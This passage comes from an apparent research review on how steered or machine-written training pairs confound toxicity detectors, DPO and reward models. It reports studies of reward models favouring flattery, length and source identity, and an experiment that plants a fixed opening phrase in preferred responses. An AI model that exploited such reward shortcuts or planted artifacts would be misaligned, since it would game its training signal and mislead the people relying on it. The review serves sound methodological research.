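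Steering changed these qualities significantly in 424 of 495 tests. Answers became more ambiguous in 94% of the tests for that quality, more contradictory in 91% and more metaphorical in 76%, regardless of the target behaviour. Repetition rose in 61%. Other changes depended on the model. For example, steering made reasoning deeper in Qwen but shallower in Llama and Gemma. The best control text should therefore come from the same model as the undesirable text.

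The judge agreed only moderately with a human annotator on most of the qualities, so its scores are rough. Still, random errors would be unlikely to produce the same three changes across so many behaviours.

In the replacement experiment, steering worked best for unfaithfulness and worst for toxicity. One reason may be that steering tends to cause contradictions whatever the trait. An answer that contradicts its source document is unfaithful by definition, so these contradictions could provide the content an unfaithfulness detector needs, whereas in toxic text they are only an artifact.

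Adarsh and colleagues also tried to repair the text by adding a second vector that pushes an affected quality back to its normal level. This worked in 78% of cases overall, but in only 48% of cases involving repetition. They tried it only on answers where steering had moved a quality from one end of the scale to the other. The repair is also a form of steering, so it could introduce new artifacts.

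### Fake news with all four cells

The most complete two-by-two experiment concerns fake news and machine writing, not steering. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, collected real and fake articles written by people. They then had ChatGPT write fake articles and paraphrase real ones. They trained detectors on different mixtures and measured accuracy separately in each cell. These are the results for RoBERTa-large, a widely used text classifier:

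| Fake training articles | Real training articles | Human real | Machine real | Human fake | Machine fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 83.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| One-third machine | Human | 77.3% | 21.5% | 80.4% | 99.6% |
| Machine | Human | 97.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 99.8% |
| Machine | Machine | 85.4% | 85.7% | 43.7% | 99.5% |
| Half machine | Half machine | 66.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 99.3% |

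The third row has the same structure as a training set with steered text on one side only. The detector caught nearly every machine-written fake, but it missed 88% of the human-written fakes and called 80% of the paraphrased real articles fake. It had mostly learned to recognise ChatGPT, but it had also learned a little about truth, because a pure detector of machine writing would have accepted almost none of the paraphrased real articles.

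The detector in the second row was trained with machine text in only a third of its fake articles. It did about as well on human-written news as one trained entirely on human text, but it labeled as fake nearly four-fifths of the real articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. Deshpande and colleagues' detectors could have the same fault when trained on a mix of steered and real undesirable text, and their test would not reveal it because it contains no harmless steered text.

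In the fourth row, both sides are machine-written, so a classifier can no longer infer the label from the source. Average accuracy on human-written news rises from 55% to 65%, compared with 81% after training on human articles. Matching the source thus recovers a little over a third of the lost accuracy. For the four other large classifiers in the study, it recovers between 7% and 25%.

Most of the loss must have other causes. One may be that ChatGPT wrote the fake articles from scratch but only paraphrased the real ones. Su and colleagues found that these fake and real articles differed more in length than human-written ones did, so the detectors had a new shortcut. For steered text, this suggests generating both sides of each contrast pair with the same model, steering method and sampling rule.

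### Machine-written toxic text in place of human text

Replacement has also worsened models that rewrite toxic sentences politely. Pletenev and colleagues trained such a model on a modified version of ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences written by people with neutral versions. They kept the neutral sentences but replaced the toxic ones with output from generators whose activations had been altered to remove refusals. They then tested the model on toxic text written by people. The main score combines politeness, preserved meaning and fluency.

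The model trained on human text scored 0.481, and the models trained on the five synthetic sets scored between 0.428 and 0.459, a loss of 5% to 11%. The models trained on synthetic text left between 36 and 45 different insults in the test sentences, compared with 34 for the model trained on human text. When the researchers built the pairs from movie reviews, the score fell to between 0.322 and 0.362. This changed both the subject matter and the source of the toxicity, so only the 5% to 11% loss measures the effect of replacing human text with synthetic text.

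In this experiment, the rewriting model receives only toxic sentences, so it has no label to guess from their source. Its loss in performance must therefore come mainly from the content of the synthetic sentences, such as their narrower range of insults. A detector trained on the same text could lose more, because it could also learn to recognise the generator.

Results for detectors are more encouraging when both classes include machine text. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) replaced some or all of a cyberbullying dataset with synthetic text and reported performance close to that of a classifier trained on authentic data. When they replaced all of it, both classes were machine-written.

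In PersonaHate, Zhang and colleagues had eight language models write short monologues in which a character expressed positive or negative views of one of 34 groups. Several judges labelled each text as hateful or not, so the label did not depend on what the prompt had asked for. A small classifier, DeBERTa-v3, trained on 67,000 of these texts, averaged an F1 score of 77.5% on four other datasets, three of which consist mainly of human posts. Four existing detectors averaged between 71% and 79% on the same datasets.

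Machine-written hate speech can therefore train a detector that works on human text. The comparison with existing detectors does not isolate the effect of the text's source, because the training data also differ in size and subject. The monologues also came from ordinary prompts rather than steering. But the method has two features that the steered datasets lack: both classes are machine-written, and the labels come from reading the text. Datasets built with a steered generator could adopt both.

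## Preference and reward models when the label follows the source

In several well-known preference-training methods, the two texts of a pair come from different sources, and which one is labeled preferred depends only on its source. None of these methods steers a generator, so their results apply to steered pairs only by analogy. But the pairs have the same structure, and researchers have studied them on a much larger scale than steered pairs.

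Some of these methods train a reward model, a language model that learns from preference pairs to score responses. They then train another model to produce responses that score highly. DPO skips the reward model.

### Opposed prompts and self-play

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had the same language model write both replies in each pair. One prompt asked for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one, and they automatically labeled the reply to the first prompt as preferred. They advise keeping the two prompts as similar as possible, for example by changing only "harmless" to "harmful", so that the replies do not differ in unintended ways.

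Similar prompts can produce replies that differ in more than harmlessness. In one printed example, a user wants to make an abusive claim about someone. The harmless reply is a sober 36-word warning, while the harmful one is breezy, runs to 19 words and ends with an exclamation mark. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to score length and tone as well as harmlessness.

Human raters compared the resulting models with models trained on AI-labelled pairs, in which a language model picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. The two scores in each comparison add up to nine. When a 7-billion-parameter model made the data, RLCD won on harmlessness by 5.62 to 3.38, but with a 30-billion-parameter model the margin shrank to 4.71 against 4.29. Labelling by source therefore helped mainly when the model used for AI labelling was a poor judge. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment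 Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that labels based on source can also be wrong, since a model can misunderstand its instructions and produce a "harmless" reply that is not the better one. The paper's method adds a score from the model itself.

RLCD has one advantage over the PPLM pairs because it pushes both replies with an instruction. Any artifact of following such an instruction therefore occurs in both and can't be used to predict the label. Activation steering could do the same by adding the vector for one reply and subtracting it for the other. Adarsh and colleagues found that steering usually made answers more ambiguous and contradictory whatever the target, so these flaws should then appear in both replies.

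Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which makes the source the explicit training target. The preferred text is an answer from the fine-tuning dataset, and the undesirable text is the model's own answer to the same prompt. Training maximizes the gap between their scores, which Chen and colleagues describe as the degree of belief that a text came from the dataset rather than from the model. The objective therefore rewards telling the two sources apart and contains no measure of quality.

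The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the model's previous version as the reference. If training reaches the optimum, the next version of the model is

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_t$ is the current model, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset, and $\lambda$ limits the size of the change. Suppose that 20% of the dataset's answers open with a disclaimer, 10% of the model's answers do, and the two sources are otherwise identical. With $\lambda = 1$, the next version opens with the disclaimer 20% of the time, and with $\lambda = 2$ about 14% of the time. It makes no difference whether the disclaimer is useful.

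One of the paper's examples has this ambiguity. When asked how commuters in Southampton travel, the original model gave exact percentages that it had probably invented. The dataset's answer opened with a disclaimer about having no access to current data. After one round of training, the model gave no percentages and opened with nearly the same disclaimer. It may have learned to be careful about facts, or only to copy an opening sentence.

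OpenAI's models generated the dataset's dialogues, although Chen and colleagues call the answers human. Training on 50,000 of the prompts raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, with smaller gains in each successive round. We would expect gains to shrink as the two sources become harder to tell apart. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) reports that this weakening training signal can make later rounds unstable.

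SPIN is meant to make a model imitate the preferred source, so learning to recognise that source is not a failure. With steered pairs, the preferred source is usually an ordinary model, and researchers want the learner to avoid one trait of the steered source and ignore its other traits.

### What the loss would learn from steered pairs

The same reasoning shows what a perfect learner would get from steered pairs. This extension is our own and does not come from Chen and colleagues. Suppose that the label always follows the source and that the two texts of a pair are drawn independently for the same prompt. The score that minimises the logistic loss is then

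$$s(x,y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{pref}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{und}}(y \mid x)}$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here $p_{\text{pref}}$ and $p_{\text{und}}$ are the probabilities that the preferred and undesirable sources would write the text. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, because the difference between two texts' scores is the log-odds that the first one came from the preferred source.

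PPLM tries to sample from $p(y \mid x)\,p(a \mid x,y)$, the ordinary model's probability times the guiding classifier's probability of the trait $a$. If it did so perfectly, and the ordinary model wrote the preferred text by normal sampling, nearly everything in the ratio would cancel:

$$s(x,y) = -\log p(a \mid x,y) + \text{constant}$$

The learner would reproduce the guiding classifier's predictions, including its errors. If the classifier rates two texts 10% and 90% likely to be toxic, their scores would differ by $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

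Real steering only approximates this formula, and every deviation from it also affects the score. If steering doubles a word's probability wherever it could occur, each appearance of the word lowers a text's score by about 0.69, regardless of the word's meaning. Repetition and incoherence also lower the score. In the PPLM pairs, any token that greedy decoding would not have chosen lowers it too.

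No finite training run reaches this optimum, so it matters which parts of the ratio a model learns first. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) compares separate reward models with implicit ones, which score a text by a language model's own probabilities, as DPO does. The implicit models rely more on superficial token-level cues and often generalise worse, especially when the wording changes. DPO may therefore be more likely than a separate reward model to rely on words that a steered generator uses unusually often.

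### Learning from a weaker model

A difference between sources can also teach something useful. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that training a model to prefer mediocre text to worse text can improve it, even if it already writes as well as the better source. They paired responses from a small model with responses from a smaller one, always labelled the larger model's response as preferred, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the pairs with DPO. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills.

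| Source of preferred text | Source of undesirable text | Preferred source's own score | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

Much larger models wrote many of the responses in the original Tülu 3 data, and GPT-4o judged them, at a cost of about $10,000. The cheap pairs worked just as well. Tülu's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76.0% to 83.4% with the Qwen 3B pairs. A model that had learned only to sound less like a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen probably would not have improved this much on these problems, although better formatting can also raise such scores.

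Geng and colleagues also compared labelling by model size with labelling by GPT-4o on the same texts. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label for 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size-based labels, so labelling by source did no measurable harm here.

Another experiment reversed the labels. Llama-3.1-8B initially averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. It averaged 64.3 after training to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 63.2 after training on the opposite preference. The direction of the preference therefore matters, though both changes are small. The reversal cannot separate the effect of quality from that of style, because it flips the labels for both at once.

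A third experiment shows how strongly DPO can amplify a superficial difference. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Geng and colleagues trained it on pairs in which the preferred text had three headings and the undesirable text had two:

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on texts with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
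| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings on both sides | 6.1 |

After training on texts that differed by one heading, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, going far beyond anything in either text. If steered text is consistently a little shorter or more repetitive than the preferred text, DPO could exaggerate that difference in the same way. In the last row, a feature that was equally common in the preferred and rejected texts hardly changed, which is more reassuring.

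A better source does not guarantee an improvement. The gains grew with the difference in quality up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Tülu got worse when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen wrote the preferred text and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one wrote the undesirable text. Geng and colleagues suspect that both Qwen models were so much better than Tülu that training it to avoid the undesirable text suppressed good behaviour.

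The paper also proves a version of its hypothesis for a linear classifier, the student, which learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. The student's average update points along the difference between the two teachers. In one example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, the paper's formulas imply that only about 5% of the squared length of the difference between the teachers lies along the true direction, and the other 95% comes from their errors. The student still improves because random errors in a high-dimensional space rarely line up with its own.

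A learner can therefore benefit from a pair of sources even when most of the differences between them are irrelevant. But in this example the student improves at most from 80% to about 80.2%, and further training makes it worse. The argument also relies on the errors being random, whereas a steered generator's artifacts are systematic and may do damage that random errors would not.

### Labelling by score

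Researchers can avoid labelling by source if one model writes both texts under the same conditions. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a model without safety training, write five replies to each toxic online comment by ordinary sampling. They scored the replies for toxicity with a probe on the model's activations, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the least toxic reply to the most toxic one. A second version used a text classifier instead of the probe.

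The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe, 15% with an average of ten probes and 11% with the text classifier. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and one training run, so the methods differ by only a few replies. The classifier's advantage is also doubtful because the same classifier measured the final toxicity. Still, pairs without steered text roughly halved toxicity, so a large reduction does not require a steered generator.

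The label in these pairs cannot be inferred from the model or the sampling rule, so the remaining problem is the scorer's bias. If the probe gives short replies high toxicity scores, they will be labeled undesirable more often. Unlike a steering artifact, this bias need not appear in every pair.

This method needs a model that produces the unwanted behavior fairly often. If each reply has an independent 23% chance of being toxic, about 73% of sets of five contain at least one toxic reply. If the chance is 1%, only about 5% do. Wehner and Fritz used a model without safety training because the safety-trained version rarely produced toxic replies.

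Steering could solve that problem without determining the labels. Researchers could draw five replies from a generator steered at a single strength, then have people or an independent classifier choose the most and least toxic. Both replies in the pair would be steered, so steering itself would no longer identify the undesirable one. Some confounding could remain if the more toxic replies were also more repetitive.

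### What reward models learn from ordinary pairs

Reward models can learn shortcuts even from human preference labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models overvalue five features of machine-written answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to show more of it, then rewrite those versions to remove it, and they compared the two rewrites. Both texts had passed through the rewriter, which should cancel most artifacts of rewriting, a precaution that steered pairs usually lack.

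Three people judged each pair. On average, people slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). Reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with it in more than 50% of cases for vagueness and jargon, but in only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked.

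The imbalances in the training data were much milder. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. When only one used list formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. If reward models can turn imbalances like these into strong preferences, an artifact that appears in every undesirable text and no preferred one should be very easy to learn.

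*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traces some of a reward model's biases to the language model it is built on, so the training pairs may not be the only cause. An audit of steered data would therefore need to compare the trained model with the same model before training on the pairs.

Reward models also respond to which model wrote a text. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this with PRISM, a set of human preferences that includes responses from 21 language models. They trained the same small reward model 25 times, leaving each preference pair out of five runs. A pair's memorisation score is the model's average probability of ranking it correctly in runs that included it, minus the average in runs that left it out.

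On PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote a response was among the strongest predictors of reward model performance. The reward models had learned which models people usually preferred, and they made many more errors on unseen pairs in which people had rejected a response from a generally favoured model. They did better on such pairs when the pairs had been in their training data, which suggests that they memorised the exceptions. These results are correlational, and they concern individual models, not the companies that built them.

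Which model wrote an answer is a useful clue in PRISM because some models write better answers than others. This clue fails for exceptions, which in steered data are harmless steered text and toxic text from other sources.

Verhoeven and colleagues used a second dataset in which the same model wrote all the responses in a pair, so the model's identity could not reveal the label. In that dataset, one of the strongest predictors of memorisation was whether the user had at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Removing one clue about the source may therefore leave others.

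Newer and stronger reward models have similar problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five high-quality reward models and found biases toward particular language models' styles and toward answer order, along with the familiar biases toward length and flattery.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes two easy checks for manufactured pairs. The first is to train a classifier on style features alone and see whether it can predict the label. The second is to paraphrase every response and see whether a reward model still makes the same choices. Passing the second check would not show that steered text is free of artifacts, because the traces that Pletenev's probe detected had survived a paraphrase.

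These audits show that reward models readily learn which source wrote a text. None of them used steered text as the undesirable side, so they don't show how much of a steered generator's artifact a reward model would learn.

### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases with further training on edited pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the preferred response as the winner. Training on these pairs cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, almost unchanged.

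Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the new pairs overcorrected for these last two features because the reward models had not overvalued them.

The new pairs also contain a confound, because GPT-4o rewrote every losing response and no winning one. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by penalising GPT-4o's rewrites. Both responses in each test pair were rewrites, so such a penalty probably doesn't explain the improvement, but the test also wouldn't reveal it.

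This repair would make the problem worse if applied unchanged to steered pairs. It adds the unwanted feature to rejected responses because reward models score it too highly. A learner trained on steered pairs has the opposite fault, since it penalises repetition or an overused word in addition to the trait. Adding more repetition to the undesirable side would strengthen that penalty.

A detector would need the reverse, such as harmless text with added repetition, still labeled "harmless." For DPO, marking repetitive text as preferred could teach the model to repeat itself, so adding the same amount of repetition to both sides would be safer. In the experiment with headings, a feature that was equal on both sides had almost no effect.

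Either version removes only artifacts that researchers have noticed and can add without changing anything else. Overused words and length are good candidates, unlike a faint statistical trace that nobody can describe.

### Re-pairing responses across prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RRM*, developed a way to correct for artifacts without identifying them first. They define an artifact as any feature, such as length or bold type, that affects the preference but depends only on the responses, not on the prompt. To cancel the effect of these features, they combine each prompt with responses to two other, randomly chosen prompts and label the new pairs by fixed rules. A response written for the prompt is preferred to any response written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts are labeled a tie.

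The method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57% on difficult chat questions and from 78.54% to 83.90% on safety, but fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on reasoning. These were good results when the paper first appeared in 2024, though stronger reward models have followed. Models trained with the repaired reward model wrote shorter answers. Leaving out the ties changed the trained models' scores only slightly.

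Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses. When reward models then picked the best of several new responses, the repaired model was less likely than the ordinary model to choose one with this opening. Steering is a harder case because every undesirable text from a steered generator may carry the generator's artifact, whereas 90% of the preferred responses here lacked the planted opening.

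Applied to steered pairs, the rules would turn each original pair into 14 new comparisons, eight of which set a harmless text against a steered toxic one. The harmless text would win two of these, lose two and tie four. If a tie counts as half a win, the new comparisons would not favor harmless text for a learner that ignored the prompt. With the original pair included, the harmless text would score five out of nine, or 56%, compared with 100% on the original pair alone.

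The repair therefore weakens the artifact and toxicity equally as clues. In all nine comparisons, the harmless text is also the unsteered one, so no rule can separate toxicity from the artifact. Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary training has the same limit when an artifact and real quality are perfectly correlated, and re-pairing doesn't break that correlation when one source wrote all the undesirable text.

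Their definition of an artifact also covers much of toxicity itself, because an insult is usually toxic whatever the prompt. But a continuation that drifts from its prompt is a poor match for that prompt in particular, so under this definition the mismatch counts as a real difference in quality. On steered pairs, the method could therefore suppress some of the concept and keep an artifact such as lost coherence.

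The rules also can rank a toxic response to the right prompt above a harmless response to the wrong one. Liu and colleagues justify this by assuming that a rejected response is still acceptable, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary chat data, where the rejected answer may be only slightly worse, but it makes little sense if researchers steered the generator to write abuse.

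Ties could still be useful if they compared different texts. Researchers could take two harmless replies to the same prompt from the same generator, one ordinary and one steered toward politeness or formality, and label the pair a tie. The replies would differ in steering but not in toxicity, so a reward model that penalised steering would get these pairs wrong. This would add the harmless steered text of the two-by-two design to training, which neither repair does as published.
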